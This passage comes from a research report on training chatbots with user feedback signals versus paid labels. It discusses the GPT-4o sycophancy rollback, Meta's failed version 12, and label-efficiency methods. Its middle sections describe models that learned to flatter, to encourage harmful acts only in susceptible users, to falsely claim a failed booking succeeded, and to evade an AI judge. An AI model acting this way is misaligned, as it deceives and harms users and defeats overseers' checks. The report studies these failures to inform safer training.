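It is less clear which rewards caused the failure. The reward that visibly rose too far was the win rate from the preference model, which Meta trained on paid labels. But *CharacterFlywheel* gives the failure of version 12, along with the biases of the user-signal models, as a reason for not using those models directly in reinforcement learning. This implies that version 12 was trained on user signals, but Meta never says so or gives their weight. The failure is therefore poor evidence that business signals are more dangerous than labels.

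### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including changes to memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say how much weight each reward had, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

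OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B test, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test, which it later called the wrong decision.

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that the released version, known internally as HH, had stood out among several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel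 to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never became a formal finding.

HH also did well on daily visits, so a company that had used return visits instead of thumbs would probably still have released it. The objections came from expert testers and, after the release, from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who, like the people who click on thumbs, are not a random sample.

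After the withdrawal, OpenAI went back to a version called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. OpenAI chose GG over earlier versions because they lacked its gains in maths, science and coding.

In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It later promised to block releases over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B tests look good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said that it watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

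Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A business goal can have a similar effect to a training reward if it influences which of several trained models the company releases.

### The few users who reward harm

An average over all users can hide serious harm to a small fraction of them. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. If half of all users normally return and a new model drives away an extra 0.07%, detecting the change would take about 8 million users per version by the earlier formula. The signal could even improve if the people at risk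 came back more often.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would single out users susceptible to manipulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the chatbot saw a short description of each user and acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Susceptible users gave high ratings when it encouraged the behaviour, while the others rewarded sound advice.

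Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. The result held when the descriptions did not mention that these users were gullible. This happens because a model earns more reward by treating the two groups differently than by treating them alike.

The way the experiment selected its training data may explain why so few users were enough. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that each round took 160 conversations and trained on the ten rated highest and the ten rated lowest. About three of the 160 would involve susceptible users. If the chatbot pleased the users in all three, those conversations could make up three of the ten highest-rated examples.

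In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users could not see the error. They gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid labels are safer in this respect. A model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas a user's messages reveal a lot about the user. Paid labels lose this advantage when annotators judge their own conversations with the model.

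The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each response. Their results show what training does if some people reward harmful advice, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings was unrealistic, and argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of users do so.

Eshuijs and colleagues repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and made half of the users susceptible. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the susceptible users than the others. For therapy chatbots, this difference was smaller in larger models (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size). It was greater in larger models when a general chatbot gave advice on trying something harmful (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72).

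Further tests suggested that the difference arose because the therapist role made larger models more cautious and because the therapy prompts stated the user's vulnerability openly. In the other settings, the models had to infer it from how the user wrote, and larger models were better at this. Size itself did not reduce harm, since in the therapist role two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training did about as much harm as the smallest chat models.

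Williams and colleagues also found the effect in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show what today's strongest models would do. But the later study makes it unsafe to assume that more capable models will not show the effect.

### Weights, ceilings and filters

Developers can avoid maximising one signal without limit by giving it a small weight, adding other rewards, stopping training early or filtering the data. All of these helped in some cases, but less than developers might expect.

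Meta's lower weight of 0.1 mostly had smaller effects, both good and bad. It produced about a third of the extra hearts that the weight of 0.3 did, and a little over a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes from this version and considered it a good balance. But the share of responses with "bye" still almost tripled, follow-up questions fell by half, and safety violations rose as much as with the higher weight. Finding that balance also required testing both versions live and having people read the responses.

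When rewards are added together, a model can make up for a loss on one with a gain on another, and a small change in the weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the primary reward and 1.0 higher on a reward for thumbs-ups. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs-up reward a weight of 0.1, the flattering answer's total is 0.1 lower, and under the ideal solution with β at 0.1 its odds against the plain answer fall to about a third of their starting value. If the thumbs-up weight is 0.3, its total is 0.1 higher and the odds almost triple. Halving the primary reward's weight while keeping the thumbs-up weight at 0.1 would give the two answers equal totals, which may be roughly how GPT-4o became sycophantic.

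Han and colleagues suggest that future work use a stricter rule, counting hearts only for responses that already score well on helpfulness. The chatbot could then no longer trade helpfulness for hearts, though any faults in the helpfulness model would remain.

After version 12, Meta decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally be around 60%. The table gives the win rates of all publicly released versions, with the changes in breadth and depth that the A/B tests measured.

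| Version | Win rate, real users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

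Version 14 exceeded the limit on real users' prompts, although *CharacterFlywheel* presents the later versions as having kept to it. Strictly enforcing the limit would have blocked versions 14 and 11, which had the largest and second-largest gains in breadth, as well as version 12. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Meta also treats a large gap as a warning sign, but a rule based on a single failure could easily be wrong.

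Filtering had mixed results in Williams and colleagues' experiments. When an AI judge removed harmful conversations from the training data, some of the bad behaviour declined. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, which the judge was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety data hardly reduced the harm to susceptible users, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The safety data did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model was safer than it was.

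Another defence is to score each response with several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-optimisation. It helps less when the reward models all make the same error. For example, ten reward models trained on Meta's hearts would probably all give high scores to a goodbye.

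## What labels and behaviour reveal about what users value

Suppose that a company could remove every random error and every selection bias from its data. It would know exactly what each user clicked on or gave a heart to, and exactly which response each annotator preferred. It would still have to work out from this what is good for its users. The usual argument for training on behaviour has two premises and a conclusion:

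1. People choose what they value.
2. The product's records capture those choices.
3. A model that maximises the recorded choices therefore serves its users.

Economists call the idea behind the first premise revealed preference. It is attractive because nobody has to decide for other people what is good for them, and it often works. For example, someone who buys the same bread every week probably likes it.

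### Impulsive and considered choices

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a person looking through posts or videos, based on the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while wishing the host would take it away. If the host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl, the guest is worse off, although refilling a bowl of salad would do no harm.

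The person has a considered self and an impulsive self. The considered self gets an average value of v from each item and, after each one, still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the considered self has had enough. The average number of items per visit is

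1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term counts the items that the considered self wanted, and the second counts those that the person views on impulse afterwards. The average net value of a visit is

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The table uses invented numbers, with v at 2 and W at 1.

| | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 80% | 9 | 1 |
| Less compulsive content | 80% | 50% | 6 | 4 |
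| More compulsive content | 80% | 83% | 10 | 0 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 83% | 80% | 10 | 2 |

Making the content less compulsive shortens visits by a third and quadruples their value. In an A/B test that measured time spent, this improvement would look like a serious failure. The last two changes both lengthen visits from nine items to ten, but one doubles their value and the other makes them worthless. A company that measures only visit length cannot tell which of these two changes it has made.

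If p rises any further, a visit leaves the person worse off, and the considered self, which decides whether to open the product, stops opening it. As content becomes more compulsive, time spent therefore peaks just before the user quits, when visits are worth nothing to them.

Compulsive content is not always bad, because the quality that makes an item compulsive may also make it more enjoyable. If the average value of an item is 2 + 0.8p, a visit is worth 5 when p is zero, 6 when p is 50% and 4.2 when p is 80%. Visits lengthen from five items to six to nine, so time spent rises with the value of a visit at first, then keeps rising as the value falls.

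In this model, return visits are a better signal than time spent, because the considered self decides whether to return. This fits the experiment at Chai, where rewarding long conversations improved retention less than rewarding accepted responses. But a person in the model returns whenever a visit has positive value, so return visits cannot distinguish a visit worth 1 from one worth 4.

The model shows that time spent and value can diverge, but not how often this happens. It also treats the preferences people hold on reflection as their real ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) questions this kind of choice, because people have preferences over different time horizons and it is unclear which should have authority. Someone who plans to read history every evening but watches comedies instead may be giving in to impulse, or may like comedies more than they admit.

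### What a click is evidence of

The second premise fails when people act for reasons that have little to do with value. They reply to a post because it made them angry, or click on it to find out what it is. Twitter users sometimes marked a tweet as a favourite to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to infer value from many signals at once. They used three days of data on how Twitter users responded to notifications that recommended tweets. Their method needs one signal, called an anchor, whose meaning the designer assumes. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who presses it values the tweet. If users rarely press the button on tweets they have replied to, for example, a reply is probably a sign that they value the tweet.

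An invented example shows how much the estimated value of a clicked notification depends on the assumed rate of button presses. Users value 1,000 of 2,000 notifications and press the button on 20, or 2%, of the other 1,000. They click on 500 of the 2,000 and press the button on eight of those. If users press the button on 2% of the unwanted notifications they click, eight presses imply that 400 of the 500 were unwanted, so a clicked notification has only a 20% chance of being valuable. But people often look at a tweet before deciding that they dislike it, so they are more likely to press the button on an unwanted notification after clicking it. If that rate is 4%, eight presses imply 200 unwanted notifications, and the chance of value is 60%.

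Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem with the real data. The table shows the inferred probability that a user valued a tweet, with and without a link in the model from looking at the tweet to pressing the button. The starting probability was 50%.

| User's behaviour | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
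| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

Both columns come from the same records. The researchers preferred the second, partly because they expected most of these behaviours to be good signs, which is reasonable but did not come from the data. They also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. They acknowledge that the choice of anchor and the structure of the model define what "value" means.

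The model picked up differences that fixed weights would miss. When users opened the notification from the home screen, a long stay in the app raised the chance of value from 69% to 91%. When they clicked it inside the app, where they might have stayed anyway, a long stay made almost no difference (64%, compared with 65% for a click alone). The researchers recommend testing such a measure against users' survey answers and asking people why they behaved as they did. In their own evaluation, they mainly checked whether the inferred values were plausible. Such methods cannot recover value if a product records only clicks.

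### What Twitter users said they wanted

Asking users directly avoids some of this guesswork. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, ranked by predicted engagement. The other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the two sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

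The table gives the differences between the algorithm's choices and the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

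Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm chose their tweets than when they saw the newest first. When asked, however, users only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political choices less than the political tweets in the newest-first feed. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and it was misleading for political tweets.

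The researchers then simulated a third timeline by keeping the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about 20. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's choices. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, which made the timeline more one-sided. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

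This simulation drew on a small set of tweets, and the engagement algorithm had already selected half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without making the timeline more one-sided. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study measured immediate reactions rather than lasting changes in opinion.

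### Flattering advice

People may also prefer answers that leave them worse off, and every measure a company is likely to collect may reflect that preference. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average than people did.

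In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. The table gives the effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

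| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the flattering version more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism. Telling people that the advice came from an AI model lowered their opinion of it but did not make them less susceptible to it.

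A company that trained a model on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the flattering version. The GPT-4o update showed that a flattering model can do well in an A/B test, and this study also measured how flattery affects what people intend to do next.

One weakness of the comparison is that both versions were extreme. Many people would prefer flattery to a chatbot that always blames them, and a tactful answer that mentions the other person's point of view might have beaten both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because readers often took neutral answers as approval. How much harm the flattery did in the real conflicts is also uncertain. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the study that they asked for ambiguous disputes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined disputes,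 where outsiders had agreed on who was at fault. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, rather than whether people apologised or came back.

### What an immediate reaction cannot show

A thumbs-up that a user gives within seconds cannot reflect regret they feel later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs ratings of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of positive ratings than conversations in general. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted on the model's advice or adopted its value judgements, and these users often expressed regret.

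Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. People have no reason to regret a false belief they still hold, so delaying their rating helps only if they discover the error first.

The reaction also comes from only one of the people an answer affects. If a chatbot helps someone write a cruel message, the sender may rate the answer highly, but the recipient cannot rate it. The friend or partner on the other side of the disputes in the *Science* study is in the same position.

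Users can react only to what a product shows them. Suppose a user rates a chatbot's answer 6 out of 10 but would have rated a different answer, which the model never wrote, 9 out of 10. The 6 is accurate, but it doesn't show that a better answer was possible. A/B tests have the same limit because they compare only existing versions of a product.

*Constructive Alignment* argues that people form some of their preferences while interacting with AI systems, so a model in training can earn better reactions by changing what users want. Even perfect records of satisfaction would not show whether the model had done this or had served the wants users already had.

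### What labels can and cannot show

Preference labels can cover cases that users' behaviour leaves out. Trained annotators can compare any two responses, including ones that no user has seen. For about $4,700, they can judge 1,000 pairs of responses to medical emergencies before any user faces such an emergency. If the guidelines tell them to, they can also consider the person who would receive a cruel message. They can explain their choices too, though their explanations are not always reliable.

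Annotators usually answer a different question from users. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that labels mostly record how well a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than what the annotator would want for themselves. The wording of the question therefore matters a great deal. In the paper's hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but this does not settle whether a model should write them once the interests of copyright holders count too.

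Annotators don't live with the consequences of the advice they judge. Someone comparing two answers about whether to leave a job will not lose the salary or work for the new employer. Even a careful annotator has to guess what the advice will lead to, and knows less than the user about the user's life. Participants in the *Science* study who judged somebody else's imagined dispute still rated flattering replies higher, which suggests that judging another person's situation is not enough to stop people from preferring flattery. However, they had been asked to put themselves in that person's place, which an annotator need not do.

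*RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulation of the consequences of a model's advice before they judge it. For example, an annotator might prefer the friendlier of two shopping assistants until they see that its customer bought a laptop that cannot run the software the customer needs. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, models trained on such judgements served users better than models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained satisfied. The method depends on predicting the outcome correctly, which is much easier for buying a laptop than for choosing a career. *RLHS* acknowledges that long chains of cause and effect may need a more elaborate simulation.

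### Asking users later

A delayed survey combines some advantages of labels and behavioural data. A company could ask a random sample of users whether a model's advice had helped, a week after they received it. Unlike annotators, these users have lived with the result, and the company can ask them directly what it wants to know instead of inferring it from clicks.

The main difficulty with stated preferences is collecting them. Milli and colleagues note in their Twitter audit that platforms rarely observe these preferences, whether through surveys or buttons such as "Do not recommend". People who answer also differ from those who don't. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) describes a model that inferred ratings for customer-service chats that customers had not rated. These customers had probably had worse experiences, so the average of the actual ratings was too high.

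Even a survey of a random sample can be biased if some users are less likely to respond than others. Suppose that 30% of users regret following some advice, and a company surveys 20,000 users. If 3% of those with regrets respond and 6% of the others do, the company gets 1,020 responses, of which only 18% express regret. It would do better to survey 400 people and pay them enough that nearly all respond. At $10 each, that costs $4,000, and the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, far less than the 12-point bias of the larger survey.

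*USM* (2024) describes a cheaper correction for surveys that appear in a feed of recommended content. One model predicts who will submit an answer, and the company uses those predictions to adjust the model that learns from the answers. In A/B tests, the rate at which users reported inappropriate content in surveys fell by 3.53%. This is also propensity weighting, so it works only to the extent that the company can use the data it observes to predict who will answer.

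Surveys may also help a business keep its users. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such correlation, and results depended on the wording and the platform's definition of retention. These are companies' own accounts, and the paper identifies no clear public evidence of the link.

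Waiting longer to survey users gives them more time to discover mistakes, but they may forget which answer they received or confuse its effects with those of other events. Users can tell within a week whether a recipe worked, but they need much longer to judge advice about a pension. Like immediate reactions, surveys leave out other people affected by the advice and cannot reveal false beliefs that the user still holds.

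### Whose value counts

The argument so far has assumed that the company wants to serve the user. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two ways a company can gain, by making users happier or by transferring value from users to itself, and revenue rises in both cases.

A shopping assistant might recommend either a $100 product worth $105 to the buyer or a $30 product worth $60. The cheaper product leaves the buyer $30 better off, and the more expensive one only $5. If buyers are equally likely to accept either, a model rewarded for revenue will learn to recommend the more expensive one. Each purchase is a real choice that benefits the buyer, but the amount paid is weak evidence of how much the buyer benefits. A subscription payment can be even weaker evidence, since some people pay only because they have forgotten to cancel.

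In advertising, the customer is the advertiser, while the person who reacts is the reader. Meta served advertisers when it trained AdLlama on clicks, but a click does not show that the reader was glad to have seen the ad. If the company also wants to count the reader's interest, it needs a separate measure, such as a survey of buyers or labels from annotators who judge whether an ad is misleading. It would then have to decide how much weight to give each side, which more click data would not settle.

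### The case against preferences as the target

Some critics think that even a perfect measure of everybody's preferences would be the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values, from reasons and from the norms around them, so a model that matches the preferences may miss what produced them.

One of their reasons is that a single reward score assumes that people can always rank their options. Someone choosing between careers in music and medicine may think neither is better without thinking they are equal. If the two were equal, an extra $100 a year in medicine would settle the choice, but for most people it would not. An annotator who must choose will still pick one, and if such choices split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model will give both options equal scores.

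Preferences also change. If they change only because a person has learned more, a model could aim for what the person would want with better information. But people's preferences also adapt to poor circumstances or an addictive product, and then there may be no better-informed version of the preference. A model that serves only current preferences might even get more reward by changing them.

Averaging many people's labels will also teach a model that certain images or phrases are harmless if most annotators fail to notice that they demean a minority. For such questions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people affected.

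"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should meet standards suited to their role, negotiated by the people affected, rather than match preferences. A good assistant, for instance, would help someone think through a hard choice without claiming to know the best answer, and would refuse to help them hurt others. It would still learn what each user wants, within those limits.

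The practical case for using preferences is that training needs something measurable. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) at the Technical University of Munich notes that preferences let practitioners assign values to options and connect them to abstract norms. This explains why the approach is popular, but it doesn't show that preferences capture what people value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

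Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this reply. They think rewards learned from preferences suit limited tasks such as planning a trip, buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh one consideration against another. They also accept preferences as evidence about values. They say paid labelling already teaches models the standards of a role, although developers describe it as matching preferences.

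Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal needs people to agree on those standards, and they may not. They argue that agreeing on rules should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome, and that people can use differently trained systems when nobody else is affected. This doesn't settle cases where one person's assistant leaves someone else worse off, and until people agree, the company that writes the guidelines sets the standard.

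Whoever sets the standard, somebody must still judge whether a particular response meets it. One practical way is to show a person two responses and ask which meets the standard better. The objection therefore changes the question that paid labellers are asked more than it changes the labelling procedure. Business signals are harder to adapt, because a user who clicks has not been asked to apply any standard.

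## Using a few labels to correct many signals

Companies often combine labels and signals because they can use labels to answer a specific question, while signals cover far more conversations. The simplest way to combine them is to train on labels and use signals in a supporting role.

### Labels lead, signals assist

Meta's chat system in *CharacterFlywheel* works this way. Its reward came mainly from paid labels, and its models of user behaviour only helped to select responses for the chatbot to imitate. Meta counts seven of the eight releases after the public launch as improvements, all except version 12, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. (Version 8 is among the seven, although its breadth fell slightly.)

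It is hard to say how much of this came from the reward. Meta introduced image generation with version 9, and this seems to account for that version's entire 1.7% gain in breadth. The next version's gain came mainly from letting the chatbot decide when to send a picture. Meta also never tested a version whose reward came mainly from signals.

The goal was engagement, so the tests don't show whether users were better off. Needless refusals in users' conversations also fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. But version 7 solved only 50.5% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was built from.

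Users' conversations may have helped most as a source of prompts. Meta trained one copy of a model on prompts from conversations with its latest version and another on prompts from conversations with older versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

### Choosing what to label

Signals can also direct annotators to the conversations most likely to contain a fault. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of a million conversations, and annotators would find a fault in 60% of the conversations with a thumbs-down and 5% of the rest. If they judge 1,000 conversations chosen at random, they will find about 55 faults. If they judge 500 with a thumbs-down and 500 without, they will find about 325.

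The second sample is much better for learning what goes wrong, but it does not directly show how often things go wrong. A company that forgot how it chose the conversations would report a fault rate of 32.5%. To estimate the overall rate, the company has to weight each group's fault rate by that group's share of all conversations, which gives 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 5%, or about 5.6%. The standard error is 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the random sample, because only half the labels went to the group that contains most of the faults.

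When the goal is to measure an average, labels should go where they reduce the error most. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method that shares a labelling budget among many tasks and learns as it goes where AI predictions are least reliable. The method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in simulations, but with only 4.5% fewer on a real survey with 68 tasks. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting simply, by using cheap scores to organise an ordinary human sample, and adding further corrections only if they justify their full cost.

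The choice of pairs also affects how much information each label gives. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about a score gap is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that one response wins. A comparison between evenly matched responses therefore gives 2.8 times as much information as one that the favourite wins 90% of the time. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, where players face opponents with similar results so far. With a small labelling budget, its version did significantly better than the other methods tested, including random pairs.

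### People for the hard cases

An AI judge can label the easy pairs and leave the doubtful ones to people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to do this at Microsoft:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how far the recorded winner outscores the loser.
3. If the recorded winner scores far below the loser, the label is probably wrong and the method reverses it. People judge the next most doubtful pairs.
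4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look safest. The method then returns to the ranking.

They ran this on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy on held-out human labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling 6% of the full dataset. A reward model trained on the relabelled data reached 91.8%. For summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with people labelling 7%. Accuracy improved much less when people labelled randomly chosen pairs, and hardly at all after five rounds without human labels.

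At the prices given earlier in this report, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $30,000, almost all of it for 6,000 human labels. Having trained annotators judge every pair would cost $469,000.

But a company would probably save less than this. The "human" judgements were labels already in the datasets, and they must have been unusually consistent. A reward model cannot predict random mistakes, so an accuracy of 91.8% means that at most about 8% of the test labels were randomly wrong, half the rate estimated for InstructGPT's annotators. With noisier labels, more of people's corrections would be mistakes, and the method would repeat each mistake several times.

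On Anthropic's data, an AI judge preferred answers from a language model trained on the resulting data to those from the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on all the human labels and 49.2% for one trained on AI labels alone. Xu and colleagues think the method beat full human labelling because it left out doubtful pairs.

The method is weak against mistakes that the AI judge makes consistently. If the judge always prefers padded answers, the reward model learns to give those answers high scores. The judge's wrong labels then look like the safest ones, so people check very few of them. Xu and colleagues do ask people about some of the safest-looking pairs, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset. That check would reveal that the judge had misunderstood the task, but probably not a bias that affects one pair in 20.

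The same idea works with more than two judges. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that sends doubtful pairs to a more expensive AI model. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an e-commerce company's system that uses either a quick answer from a model, a longer one with reasoning, or human review. Both systems depend on the cheaper judge being unsure when it is wrong.

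### Correcting an average

A random sample of labels can reveal errors that no judge is unsure about. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine such a sample with a much larger number of cheap predictions. The method also works with business signals. For an average, the formula is

estimate = average signal over all cases + average of (label − signal) over the labelled cases

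Suppose a company counts a conversation as successful if the user does not have to rephrase the question. By this signal, 70% of a million conversations succeeded. Annotators judge a random sample of 1,000 of them. In this sample, 71% succeeded according to the signal, but only 62% according to the annotators. The signal overstates the success rate by 9 points, so the corrected estimate for all the conversations is 70 − 9, or 61%.

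The formula is unbiased even if the signal is bad, because the signal's average error appears in both terms and cancels out. A good signal also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the signal and the label disagree on 150 of the 1,000 conversations, and the signal wrongly counts 120 of those as successes. The standard error is then 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the labels alone. Reaching 1.2 points without the signal would take 660 more labels, which cost about $3,100.

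A poor signal can make the estimate worse than the labels alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, describes a version that avoids this by giving the signal a weight, λ:

estimate = average label + λ · (average signal over all cases − average signal over the labelled cases)

At λ = 1 this is the original formula, and at λ = 0 it ignores the signal. The method sets λ from the labelled cases. In the example the best value is 0.73, which gives an estimate of 61.3% and makes the 1,000 labels worth about 1,860.

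*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones. If annotators judge only conversations that users rated, the correction will be right for those users and possibly wrong for everyone else. A company also must not correct a reward model with the labels used to train that model. The model's errors on those cases will be unusually small, so the correction will be too small.

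The result also inherits any bias in the labels. If annotators like flattery as much as users do, the difference between the labels and the signals will not reveal that bias.

### How many labels a signal saves

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports that when signals far outnumber labels, the best weighting reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between signal and label. The table applies this to an estimate that would otherwise need 2,000 labels from trained annotators, costing $9,380 in total.

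| Correlation | Share of labels saved | Labels saved | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 5 | $23 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 20 | $94 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 180 | $844 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 500 | $2,345 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 1,280 | $6,003 |
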